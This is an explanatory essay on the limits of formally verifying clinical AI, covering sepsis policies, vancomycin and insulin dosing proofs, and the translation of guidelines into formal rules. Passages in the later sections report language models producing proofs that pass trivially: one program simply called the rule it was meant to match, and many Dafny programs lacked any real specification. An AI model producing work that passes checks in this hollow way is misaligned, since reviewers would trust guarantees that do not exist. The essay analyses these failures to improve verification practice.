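Later work on the system has focused on the doctors who would use it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors treated simulated patients and said they would stop 83 per cent of unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of safe ones. The researchers invented the recommendations and again defined "unsafe" as extreme underdosing or overdosing, so the experiment tested whether doctors notice the kinds of hazard already on the list. A study of the AI Clinician running in real time in intensive care was due to start in 2023 with 64 participants, but its registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), dates from February of that year and lists the study's status as unknown.

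### What happens when developers add rules

Writing the missing rule can close a gap, but only if somebody knows the gap exists. Festor and colleagues expect rules to be added, and they list hazards that a fully developed system should also cover, such as rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

Other lists suggest how many gaps there are. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) chose a sudden change in vasopressor dose as the major hazard to control. Such jumps can happen because these systems consider only the patient's current state when they recommend a dose (Jia, Burden and Lawton, 2020, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*). Jia and another member of the 2021 team also worked on the AI Clinician study a year later, but its four scenarios do not include sudden changes. *Offline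 Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) uses different rules again for sepsis, requiring oxygen saturation of at least 92 per cent and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, so a policy that passes one team's checks could fail another's.

Combining all the lists would also cause problems. If every rule is a prohibition, doing nothing satisfies them all, so the rules can't conflict, but they also can't guarantee treatment. Rules that require treatment, like the ones behind scenarios A and C, fix this but make conflicts possible. For example, if a team adds a rule that forbids fluids in heart failure, the rule behind scenario C would still require fluid for a heart-failure patient with low arterial and venous pressures. Software that blocks every action that breaks a rule would then have nothing to recommend.

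Patients with several diseases are the most likely to trigger conflicts between rules, because more of the rules apply to them. Four rules form 6 pairs that could conflict, while 40 rules form 780. The solvers that check neural networks can help by searching for a patient state in which no action satisfies every rule, but someone still has to decide which rule should take priority.

Adding up penalties implicitly decides how to weigh one harm against another, sometimes with odd results. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores four risks in patients who receive vasopressors: high lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen), low urine output, low blood oxygen and high blood pressure. Its formulas assign the same penalty, 0.5, to a mean arterial pressure of 90 mm Hg, which is normal for many healthy adults, and to a blood oxygen pressure of 30 mm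 Hg, which is life-threatening. A policy guided only by this part of the score would treat the two as equally bad.

Rules can also block treatment that a patient needs. After some brain haemorrhages, the arteries in the brain go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure far above normal so that blood keeps flowing. Under Scenario B, a high enough dose would count as unsafe. An exception for these patients is easy to write in English, but the controller can apply it only if the diagnosis is among its inputs and is correct, and each further exception adds inputs that could be wrong.

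Strict rules can make a policy less effective even when they don't conflict. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) summarises a sepsis policy in which limits on vasopressor changes cut unsafe changes by 77.7 per cent. The policy's estimated reward fell from 10.9 to 8.07, still above the clinicians' 7.16. Whether the limits are worthwhile depends on how much harm sudden changes do and how reliable the reward estimates are.

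Following more rules does not necessarily improve patients' outcomes. Clinical Trials Arena reported on a trial in which an AI tool checked whether doctors were following SEP-1, an American quality measure for early sepsis care. Compliance was 82.9 per cent with the tool and 70.1 per cent without it, but intensive-care admissions and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on deaths.

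The best argument for a short list is that it can be useful without being complete. *Rewards and reprimands* compares the four scenarios to stopping a self-driving car from reversing into a wall, which makes the car safer, though not safe in every situation. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, one dose limit prevented 30 of the 80 injuries when its assumptions held. A few rules about grave hazards are also easier to check for conflicts than a long list, and doctors can more easily learn what the rules leave out.

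A short list of prohibitions can prevent only the harms it covers. The figures from Wu and colleagues' NOHARM study suggest that prohibitions alone would miss most of the severe errors in AI advice, though the cases were outpatient consultations, not drug dosing. How the prohibitions are enforced also matters. Retraining the AI Clinician with a penalty reduced its unsafe recommendations only from 20,079 to 18,929, whereas rule checks could have blocked all of those that remained.

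The clinicians' behaviour roughly indicates which rules are ready for such strict enforcement. In the situations covered by scenario B, they made the unsafe choice 2.5 per cent of the time, so blocking that choice would seldom overrule an experienced doctor, especially with an exception for brain haemorrhage. In scenario A, they made the unsafe choice 53.7 per cent of the time, so somebody should review those cases before a hospital enforces the rule, to find out whether the doctors or the rule were wrong.

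## When the patient differs from the model

Even a complete list of safety rules would protect only patients who resemble the patient model. When a real patient's body behaves differently, the controller can break a rule that it provably obeys in the model.

### One volume for every patient

The vancomycin proof uses a fixed number for the volume through which the drug spreads. Sirman and colleagues knew that this volume differs between people, because the simulation that produced their training data adjusts it for age and weight. They left the adjustment out of the safety rule because it would have made the rule non-linear, and the solver could not have checked it. The rise in drug level depends on the dose, which is the network's output, divided by the volume, which would then vary with weight, one of the network's inputs.

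The illustrative patient has a volume of 50 litres, and at a level of 25 mg/L the rule permits 969 mg. Suppose the real patient has a volume of 35 litres and is otherwise identical. At the peak, about 77 per cent of the dose is in the blood and tissues, so the same dose now raises the level by 21.4 mg/L instead of 15. The rule's own sum becomes

25 + 969 × 0.774/35 ≈ 46 mg/L,

well above the ceiling of 40. Because the rule is cautious when older drug is present, the actual peak would be only about 41.5 mg/L. That caution absorbs most of the error here, but none of it at the first dose. The largest permitted first dose, 2,583 mg, would take the 35-litre patient to 57 mg/L.

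Differences of this size are ordinary. Label text on DrugCentral, an online drug database, gives the volume as 0.3 to 0.43 litres per kilogram. The solver's check covers weights from 50 to 100 kg, so the volumes would range from 15 to 43 litres. A check that used 50 litres would overestimate the volume for everyone in that range, which is dangerous because it would treat each dose as more diluted than it is.

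Intensive-care patients tend to have larger volumes, and they vary more. *Systematic Review of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models in Critically Ill Patients* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 published models of how such patients handle the drug. Nine of them treat the body as one compartment, as the proof does. Their typical volumes range from about 42 to 107 litres, and variation between patients within a study was as high as 80 per cent.

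A hospital could estimate each patient's volume and run a separate check, but before the first dose the estimate has to come from other people's data. Xu and colleagues tested three of the published models on intensive-care patients at their own hospital in China. One of their criteria required only half the predictions to fall within 30 per cent of the measured level, yet they judged all three models unsatisfactory. A model can describe the patients it was fitted to well and still fail in another group, a problem statisticians call population shift.

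### A drug that goes into a vein

The proof's equation describes a drug taken by mouth, but very little vancomycin enters the blood that way. *Vancomycin Capsules Prescribing Information* limits the capsules to two bowel infections and warns that they do not work for other types of infection. A label on file with the FDA, the American drug regulator, requires a secure intravenous route for the injected form. The curve in the proof therefore describes a treatment that doctors would not choose for a bloodstream infection.

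An infusion raises the drug level faster than a capsule would. If the 50-litre patient received the permitted 969 mg over one hour, the one-compartment model predicts a level of about 41 mg/L at the end, just over the ceiling. A real patient's level would go higher, because the drug fills the blood before it spreads into the tissues. According to Pfizer's *clinical pharmacology* page, repeated one-hour infusions of 1 g in people with normal kidneys produce about 63 mg/L at the end of an infusion, 23 mg/L two hours later and 8 mg/L after eleven hours. The level halves in about 1.4 hours at first and in about 6 hours later, and a model with one compartment and one elimination rate can't reproduce both.

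The illustrative ceiling of 40 mg/L also looks odd given those figures, because an ordinary dose would exceed it for a while in a healthy adult. A team verifying intravenous dosing would have to decide whether the ceiling applies to that brief peak or only to the level after the drug has spread through the body.

The route of administration is a flaw in this case study, though probably a repairable one. When a drug goes straight into the blood, its level rises by at most the dose divided by the volume it first fills. This limit is still linear in the dose, and in the standard models, once the infusion ends, the level from each dose only falls. The argument from one dose to the next should therefore still hold, although someone would have to redo the proof about drug levels. Sirman and colleagues reasonably describe their method as suitable for any oral drug.

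### Kidneys that fail during treatment

The proof assumes that the elimination rate stays constant throughout treatment. Vancomycin leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Pfizer's *vancomycin hydrochloride, USP VIAL Clinical Pharmacology* gives a half-life of 4 to 6 hours with normal kidney function and an average of 7.5 days in patients with no kidneys. *A Systematic Review of Pharmacokinetic Models of Vancomycin in Adult Patients (2020-2024)* notes that the drug's behaviour varies between patients and within the same patient over time. Severe infection and vancomycin can both damage the kidneys, so patients who need the drug are among the most likely to have an elimination rate that changes during treatment.

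Suppose the illustrative patient's kidneys stop working just before the 969 mg dose. With a half-life of 7.5 days, the level would peak at about 43 mg/L and still be about 42 when the next dose was due. The solver checked the network only for levels up to the ceiling of 40, so the proof does not cover the next dose, although the network may well choose a tiny one, as it must just below the ceiling.

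Even if the drug were stopped, the level would take more than five days to fall to 25 mg/L, and until then the patient's daily exposure would stay above the guideline's upper limit of 600 mg·h/L. The dose that caused this was within the rule, and the controller could not detect the change because it has no measure of kidney function. *Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models in Non-Critically Ill Adults Patients* found that kidney function and weight were the main influences across 36 models, so blood creatinine would be an obvious sixth input.

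### An exact probability for 717 states

The sepsis study by Gross uses a different kind of patient model. Its 717 states consist of one starting state and 716 clusters of similar patient conditions, each described by the averages of 47 measurements. The model's developers used records from 2001 to 2012 to estimate how often patients moved from one cluster to another after each of the 25 treatments.

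Gross first used a model checker to find the highest and lowest survival probabilities that any policy could produce in this model. They were 0.8751 and 0.633, so treatment choices matter a good deal there. Gross then trained a neural network to copy the best policy. During further training, a check replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The finished network also reached 0.8751.

That figure is exact only if the model's transition probabilities are correct. Earlier studies estimated a policy's value from a sample of past patients, which introduces statistical error. The model checker instead calculates the probability across all the paths the policy can produce, but the transition probabilities it uses are themselves estimates.

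Some of those estimates must be weak. The model has nearly 18,000 combinations of state and treatment but only about 17,000 patients, although each patient contributed several decisions. If 20 patients received a certain treatment in a certain state and 4 died, the estimated risk of death is 20 per cent, but the data would fit a true risk from about 6 to 44 per cent. The maximum is also likely to be too high, because the search for the best policy favours treatments whose few recipients happened to do well. Small errors compound. If the true risk of death were half a percentage point higher at each of ten successive steps, survival would fall from 87.5 per cent to about 83 per cent.

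Doctors chose the treatments in the records, and they gave the most aggressive treatment to patients who looked sickest, partly for reasons that the 47 measurements don't capture. The model attributes these patients' deaths to the treatment. Practice has also changed since 2012, as Gross acknowledges.

The verified network received the average values of each state's cluster, not an individual patient's measurements, so the proof covers its choices on 716 sets of averages. A real patient's 47 values will match none of these sets exactly, and the proof does not establish what the network would do with that patient.

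This matters more because the network relied heavily on one input, the fluid dose from the previous four hours. Gross shuffled the values of each input in turn to see how much the network's choices changed, and this dose was the most important input in 93.4 per cent of states. In the records, the previous dose is a good clue to a patient's condition because a doctor chose it in response to that condition. Gross warns that the policy could fail where that link is absent. For example, a patient who arrives from another hospital without a record of fluids would look, on that input, like someone who had not needed any. The survival figure does not reflect this weakness. Gross also repeats the benchmark developers' warning that nobody should use the model to guide care.

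### Insulin, meals and exercise

Designers of insulin controllers face a patient who changes by the hour, and some of them build the variation into the proof. Singh and Basu designed theirs to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL without knowing the patient's exact constants. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Four constants that describe how the patient handles glucose and insulin stay within known ranges.
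- Meals add glucose no faster than a fixed limit. The patient does not have to announce them.
- The controller's estimates of glucose and insulin are off by no more than three standard deviations.
- The controller knows the patient's basal glucose, the level between meals.
- The patient starts inside the safe range and follows a model with three equations.

The theorem requires every estimation error to stay within three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 0.27 per cent of them will exceed that limit, which is nearly one a day with a reading every five minutes.

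The meal assumption also sets a lower limit of zero, so in the model food can add glucose to the blood but nothing equivalent can remove it. The argument that glucose never falls below 70 depends on there being no such loss, but exercise causes one. The theorem therefore might not cover a patient who goes for a run, even if the sensor is accurate and the patient hasn't eaten.

In simulations of the three-equation model, the controller kept every patient in range throughout, including in 300 runs with varied constants and meals. Singh and Basu then tried it on a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables, which they call a deliberate stress test. With three meals a day, six virtual patients spent an average of 6.6 per cent of the time above 180 mg/dL, or about 95 minutes a day. None fell below 70. This is a good result by clinical standards, since the international target is only 70 per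 cent of the time in range. But the theorem rules out any time above 180, so the guarantee did not hold for the more detailed model. Singh and Basu describe extending it to such models as an open problem. They also leave out the delay before insulin from the pump reaches the blood, although insulin delivered under the skin can take hours to act in full.

The detailed simulators are incomplete too. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) used one based on equations from 2007 and lists hydration and illness among the influences on glucose that the simulator omits.

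An earlier system combined a narrower proof with other safeguards. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built an insulin-delivery phone app and rewrote its most critical code in Dafny, a programming language with a proof checker. This exposed nine bugs, all outside the core dosing algorithms, in places like the user settings, which affected those algorithms in subtle ways. The team copied the corrected code back into the app by hand and tested that the two versions agreed. They trusted the phone's operating system and the sensor and pump hardware without verifying them.

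Their proofs include the patient's true glucose level, which the running software cannot access. Given the manufacturer's limits on sensor error, they could prove properties about the true level as well as the displayed one. One of these properties, which they call a biological invariant, compares the change in glucose with the change the software predicts. A proof can show that the software makes this comparison correctly, but not that a patient's glucose will match the prediction. The app therefore repeats the comparison throughout the day. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than predicted, the app stops the insulin, and after two hours it alerts the user and hands over control.

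One person used the full system. Over 90 days, that user's body broke the invariant 9.0 per cent of the time, or about two hours a day. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes. In the one week that the team reviewed with the user, exercise accounted for all five episodes of half an hour or more. Departures from the model were routine for this user, but data from one person can't show how common they are in other people.

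### What wider ranges and safety margins cost

A developer can respond to all these cases by proving more. If volumes vary, the developer can run the check with the smallest plausible volume, and the result then covers everyone with a larger one. But this lowers the maximum dose for everyone. With 35 litres in the rule, the largest dose for the illustrative patient at 25 mg/L drops from 969 to 678 mg.

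That patient could still get enough drug, but others could not. One example is an intensive-care patient with the median volume (63 litres) and the highest typical clearance (7.2 litres per hour) in the one-compartment models that Xu and colleagues reviewed. If the rule used this patient's own constants, the largest permitted doses would produce a long-run exposure of about 613 mg·h/L a day. If it used 35 litres, to protect small patients from overdose, no controller could achieve more than about 393, and this patient would be undertreated because the minimum target is 400.

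A less wasteful approach is to split patients into narrow weight bands and run a separate check for each, using the smallest volume in that band. The extra computing time would matter little compared with a failed treatment. The remaining margin would only have to cover differences between patients of similar weight.

For insulin, wider ranges reduce the size of the meal that the guarantee covers. Three of Singh and Basu's conditions together imply that

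meal limit < 180 × [u / (V · n)] × (P₃ / P₂).

Here u is the pump's maximum rate, V is the volume through which insulin spreads, and n is the rate at which the body clears it. P₃ measures how strongly insulin acts on glucose, and P₂ how quickly that action fades. With the average values in the paper, the meal limit cannot exceed about 12 mg/dL per minute. To cover patients whose P₂ and P₃ may each be 30 per cent off, the designer has to use the highest P₂ and the lowest P₃, which lowers this maximum to about 6.5. The other conditions may lower it further. Singh and Basu give the meal limit only as a symbol, so a patient could not tell from the theorem which meals it covers.

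Margins can also protect patients with little loss of performance. GlucOS lets a neural network give at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than a simple, cautious dosing formula would. In simulations, Venugopalan and colleagues found that this limit reduced time in range from 93.5 to 92.9 per cent for adults and from 85.2 to 82.4 per cent for adolescents. When they replaced the network with one that gave ten times too much insulin, the limit raised time in range from zero to 78 per cent. This protection seems well worth the reduction in time in range when the network works properly.

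### What a monitor can catch, and when

A developer can watch for signs that an assumption has failed instead of covering every patient in advance. The GlucOS check does this well because a new glucose reading arrives every five minutes. Vancomycin monitoring provides far less information. The controller for the 35-litre patient assumed a volume of 50 litres. Twelve hours after the first dose of 2,583 mg, the model predicts a level of 17 mg/L, but the laboratory measures 25 mg/L. A monitor would detect the gap, but only after the level had peaked at 57 mg/L more than nine hours earlier.

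The reading would not reveal the cause either. A 50-litre patient who clears the drug a third more slowly than expected would have almost the same level at twelve hours as the smaller patient. The controller would need to respond differently to each, since the smaller patient is at risk of high peaks and the other is at risk of accumulating the drug. A second blood sample could distinguish the two cases, but it would mean another needle for the patient and more work for the nurses. Insulin monitors have a similar problem. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) proposes to detect meals that a patient forgot to announce, and points out that a faulty pump or controller can also leave a patient without insulin after eating.

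A monitor also needs something safe to do when it detects a problem. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) pairs a neural insulin controller with a simple backup that takes over before the patient reaches a dangerous state. The most the backup can do is turn off the pump, because it cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. The system decides when to switch by simulating the patient with a model, so an error in the model could delay the switch. Phan and colleagues left differences between the model and the real patient to future work. Turning off the pump is also dangerous when glucose is high and the patient has little active insulin. GlucOS therefore also gives users about 15 minutes' warning of a predicted low so that they can eat sugar. Six people who tried the warnings for two months spent 1.6 per cent of their time with low glucose, down from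 2.7 per cent, though the study had no comparison group.

Bedside monitoring cannot check some assumptions. Detecting a sensor's errors requires a second measurement, and nobody can measure how a patient distributes a drug before giving the first dose. The sepsis probabilities are even harder to check. One death does not contradict a survival probability of 87.5 per cent. If the true figure were 83 per cent, a hospital would need to follow about 500 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Even then, it would learn only how patients fared under the policy. The claim that no other policy does better depends on what would have happened to the same patients with different doses, which the hospital cannot observe. A randomised trial could compare two policies, but it would have to treat some patients under each.

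## When the formal rule differs from the clinical one

Harm can occur even when no rule is missing and the patient is typical, because a team can choose a sensible clinical rule and then prove a formula that means something slightly different. The proof can't reveal the difference because the solver receives only the formula, not the clinical rule it was meant to express.

### From a sentence to a formula

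Consider an invented ward instruction: "In adults, withhold vancomycin if creatinine has risen by 0.3 mg/dL within two days, unless the patient is on dialysis." Most doctors would know what to do with it. One possible translation, with time in hours, is

*for every dose time t: if age ≥ 18, and creatinine(t) − creatinine(s) ≥ 0.3 for some s between t − 48 and t, and the patient is not on dialysis at t, then dose(t) = 0.*

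The formula specifies several details that the sentence left open. "Risen by 0.3" became a rise of 0.3 or more. "Within two days" became within 48 hours, so on a Wednesday afternoon a reading from Monday morning no longer counts. "On dialysis" became on dialysis at the time of the dose, so if the record marks only the sessions, the exception does not apply between them.

"Withhold" causes more trouble. If the patient's creatinine jumps and then stays at its new level, after 48 hours the window contains no rise, so the formula permits full doses again although the kidneys have not recovered. If nobody has measured creatinine for two days, a doctor would order a blood test, but the formula permits a dose because detecting a rise takes two readings.

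The formula has no units either. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, where a rise of 0.3 mg/dL is about 27. A controller connected to such a laboratory would apply the 0.3 threshold to micromoles and stop treating the infection after almost any rise. Sirman and colleagues state vancomycin levels in millimoles per litre, but their specification also contains numbers without units. The ceiling of 30 in the companion paper's file makes sense in milligrams per litre, but 30 millimoles per litre would be about 43 grams per litre, more than a thousand times as high.

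Implied conditions are easy to lose when someone turns a clinical instruction into a formula. If an instruction to stop an antibiotic appeared under the heading "When another antibiotic is suitable", readers would apply it only to patients who have an alternative. A formula based on the instruction alone would also stop treatment for patients who have no alternative.

### Care pathways and time

A clinical pathway is a hospital's written plan for a condition, with times for drugs and measurements and targets for the results. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating pathways into Signal Temporal Logic, a language for rules about measurements that change over time. A monitor on a ward robot would check the rules as care proceeds. The logic has an "always" operator for conditions that must hold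 at every check, and an "eventually" operator for conditions that must hold at least once within a stated window.

Their example is a patient with high blood pressure who takes pills at 07:00 and 21:00. The pathway expects blood pressure to respond one to three hours after each pill, which becomes

*always (pill taken → eventually, within 1 to 3 hours, pressure falls).*

Suppose the patient takes the evening pill at 21:00 and another by mistake at 21:02. A single fall in pressure at 23:00 satisfies the rule for both pills, so the double dose does not violate it. Detecting the error requires a separate limit of two pills in 24 hours. Standard Signal Temporal Logic cannot express a count like this, so Franchini and colleagues add a counter to the monitor.

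The limit of two pills in 24 hours has two natural readings, and both have problems. If it applies to any 24-hour period, a patient who takes one pill at 07:00, another that evening and a third at 06:55 the next morning triggers an alarm for being five minutes early. If it applies to calendar days, a patient who forgot the morning pill could take two late in the evening and two more just after midnight without triggering an alarm.

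The monitor also scores each rule by how far the patient is from breaking it. In an example trace, a blood pressure of 152 mm Hg scores −12, because it is 12 above the target range, and a reading cut short after 9 seconds scores −21. Franchini and colleagues suggest using the scores to rank alerts by severity. That would rank the interrupted reading as more severe than the high pressure, although the reading's score is presumably in seconds and the pressure's is in mm Hg.

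Nobody has deployed the system yet. The design prevents the robot from changing the rules it checks, which keeps clinicians in charge of them. But Franchini and colleagues list writing those rules as an open problem, since someone has to build the templates and justify every number in them.

### How often translations go wrong

Translating guidelines by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, did this for 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, which are drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One of the two researchers compared 565 of the resulting rules with the original text and found 80.1 per cent correct.

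In 63 of the 111 errors, the rule had lost a condition that the text only implied. For example, a recommendation from a section on treating type 2 diabetes could become a rule for everyone because it no longer mentioned diabetes. Another 14 errors distorted a condition, such as by omitting an exclusion or reversing an inequality, and 9 changed the strength or direction of the advice, as when "consider" became "recommend". Most of the rest confused one drug with another. The audit counted partial matches as failures and relied on one person's judgment, so a second auditor might have reached a different total.

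*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in rules translated from the guidance of England's NICE. The most common error was a rule that looked plausible but lacked a key component, which a reviewer can easily miss. The danger depends on the kind of rule. If a condition is missing, a prohibition forbids too much, but a rule that requires treatment may require it for patients who should not have it.

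A clinical phrase that doesn't fit formal logic can be left in words. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) describes a system that keeps in words any condition its formal vocabulary cannot express, and asks a language model to judge that condition when the answer could change the outcome. This preserves the condition's meaning, but no solver can verify the model's judgment.

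### Two readings of the same trial

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) uses two language models to translate 96 documents that list who may enter a clinical trial. The models work separately so that disagreements between their translations expose errors that neither translation would reveal alone. The first model reads a document and writes the eligibility rule in Dafny, the proof-checking language that the GlucOS team used. The second reads the same document and writes a program that decides whether a patient is eligible. It is given the names and types of the rule's variables, but none of the rule's numbers. Dafny then tries to prove that the program and the rule give the same answer for every patient.

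The separate readings are essential because models given the same extracted facts can't disagree about what the text says. In an earlier version, Maji gave both models the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt.

| Model writing the rule | Model writing the program | Agreement | One reading missed something | Direct contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
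| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

(The percentages exclude documents for which a model produced unusable output.)

The strongest pair, in the last row, agreed with each other less often than GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself. In one contradiction, one reading required patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18. Trial documents list exclusions as well as requirements, and a model has to reverse an exclusion such as "patients under 18" to state it as a requirement. Maji identifies such reversals as a recurring pattern. In another document, the readings differed only on whether 18-year-olds could take part.

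Agreement fell as the number of conditions rose. When GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles, it agreed with itself on 78.6 per cent of documents with one to three numerical conditions, 52.8 per cent of those with four to seven, and 2 of the 13 with eight or more. A disagreement rate of about 11 per cent per condition would roughly reproduce the first two figures, so agreement may be lower on long documents mainly because they contain more conditions to disagree about.

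These figures are not error rates, partly because Maji told the model writing the rule to read literally and the model writing the program to infer what the trial's designers intended. Those instructions would cause some disagreement even without misreading, and the study can't separate the two causes. Four pairings are also too few to show whether stronger models generally contradict each other more.

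Agreement does not show that the readings are correct either, because no human had prepared an answer key. Two readings can share a mistake, especially when the same model produces both. In one document, the models agreed on a rule that no patient could satisfy. Disagreement is more informative because at least one of two contradictory readings must be wrong, unless the text supports both. For the strongest pair, this implies that at least 21 per cent of all readings contained an error, which is half the contradiction rate.

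In one case, GPT-4.1-nano had to write a program that decided eligibility from age and body mass index, and Dafny had to prove that the answer always matched the rule, a function named MatchSpec. The program called MatchSpec and returned the result, without checking the patient's age or body mass index itself. The proof was valid, but the agreement was empty because Dafny was comparing MatchSpec with itself.

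According to a comment in that program, the text contained no numerical limits. The first model had found limits for both age and body mass index, so the proof had counted a disagreement as an agreement. Calling the existing rule removed the only evidence that the rule matched the document, although such reuse is often good programming. Maji found the case by searching the programs for calls to MatchSpec, a method that would miss a less direct shortcut. Removing the case lowered that pair's agreement from 14.3 to 13.2 per cent.

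### Proofs of weak rules

A high rate of successful proofs can mean very little if nobody checks what the proofs establish. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for simple coding problems, using a published method. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but only 1.9 per cent of those had a proof tied to a separately named rule. About 95 per cent contained no statement of what the result should be. For those, Dafny checked properties such as whether the program would finish. The method's example prompt has the same form, so the model was following its instructions.

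Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which rejects any proof that does not refer to a named rule. Across two sets of problems, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Faults in the tests or in the conversion to another programming language could explain some failures, but so could weak rules. In their example, a rule meant to require the largest number in a list accepts any number from zero upwards. A program that always returns zero satisfies it, much as a controller that gives almost no vancomycin satisfies a ceiling.

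A better check is to run the rule itself on right and wrong answers. Vempaty and colleagues did this for 1,316 programs that had a proof and had passed the tests. Only 535, or 41 per cent, also passed the checks on their specifications, so most of the specifications did not fully match the task even though the programs worked.

### Drug that the theorem leaves out

Experts who write formulas by hand make similar mistakes. Sirman and colleagues define a valid sequence of doses in words as one that keeps the vancomycin level at or below the ceiling. The formula beneath means only that such a sequence exists, which is trivially true because giving no drug meets the definition. The mistake is harmless because the theorem they then prove is a different, stronger statement.

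The theorem has a more serious gap. It allows any starting level up to the ceiling, so it appears to cover a patient who arrives from another ward with vancomycin already in the blood. With doses every 12 hours, its total level and its doses are

total(t) = C(D₀, t) + C(D₁, t − 12) + C(D₂, t − 24) + …

D₀ = f(starting level), and Dₙ = f(total(12n)) for every later dose,

where each dose counts only from the time the patient receives it. The starting level influences the first dose and then disappears. The Rocq code defines the doses in the same way.

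Suppose the illustrative patient starts with a drug level of 30 mg/L, all of it already absorbed. The per-dose rule permits a first dose of 646 mg. Twelve hours later, that dose contributes 4.32 mg/L and the original drug still contributes 9.04 mg/L, so the true level is 13.36 mg/L. The theorem's controller chooses the second dose as if the level were 4.32 mg/L.

| Basis for the second dose | Level used (mg/L) | Largest permitted dose (mg) | Highest total in the theorem (mg/L) | Highest true level (mg/L) |
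|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem's own total | 4.32 | 2,304 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| A blood measurement | 13.36 | 1,720 | not applicable | 37.2 |

The modelled total stays below the ceiling of 40, as the theorem guarantees, while the patient's level reaches about 46. The level could reach 49 in a patient who starts at the ceiling. The excess is temporary because, by the third dose, too little of the original drug remains to push the level over the ceiling.

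A real controller would presumably use the measured level, and the table shows that the per-dose rule would then protect this patient. But the theorem as written does not describe that controller. The repair looks simple, because adding c·e^(−kₑt) to the total, where c is the starting level, would account for the drug present at the start. This term only declines, so the argument from one dose to the next should still work, though someone would have to redo the proof in Rocq.

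Examples with the published constants would not have exposed the gap, because with those constants, almost no drug is left in the blood when the second dose is due. Rocq could not expose it either, because every step of the proof is correct and the error is in calling the sum a total.

### What the tools have to get right

A correct rule can also change as software passes it from one tool to another. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in how Vehicle transfers the rule to Rocq could invalidate their proof. A bug in Marabou could also invalidate it, since solvers of this kind generally have not been proven correct.

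The solver's result enters Rocq as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without checking. If a bug made Marabou miss a counterexample, Rocq would prove that a network is safe even though it can overdose patients, with no error in Rocq's own proof steps. For some other solvers, a tool called SMTCoq replays the result inside the proof assistant, using a checker that has been proved correct. Sirman and colleagues suggest that Vehicle could take a similar approach. This would remove the need to trust the solver, but even a perfect checker would not detect a total that omits some of the drug.

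Gaps can also remain in a project devoted to verification. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a collaboration to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In a technical post on the project, Gunton writes that the work established strong security properties for parts of the system, but also describes limitations that the developers knew about and further gaps that emerged only later.

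### When proofs become cheap

The strongest reply to these worries is that formal proof is becoming easy enough to use everywhere. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models especially well, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of verification that used to take experts years. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

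If proofs took less work, they could cover far more of an insulin app than the GlucOS team managed to verify. They could also cover the solvers and translators in the trusted base.

But Anthropic's team did not have to work out what each library was for. They automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A fuzz test feeds a program many generated inputs and checks for crashes. The guarantees cover inputs under 64 MB in a modelled processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

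"Does not crash" means much the same thing for an image decoder and a compression program, so one kind of rule worked for all 123 libraries. Drug treatment has no such common rule, because a safe level depends on the drug, the infection and the patient. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows a published standard, which is closer to checking a clinical rule. But engineers wrote that standard for programmers to implement exactly, whereas guideline authors expect doctors to fill gaps in the text.

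As proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty therefore shifts to writing the rules. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach this conclusion about software in general, though they also value formalisation as a way of finding bugs. Wayne (2026) makes the same point in *What TLA+ can and can't check*: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified".

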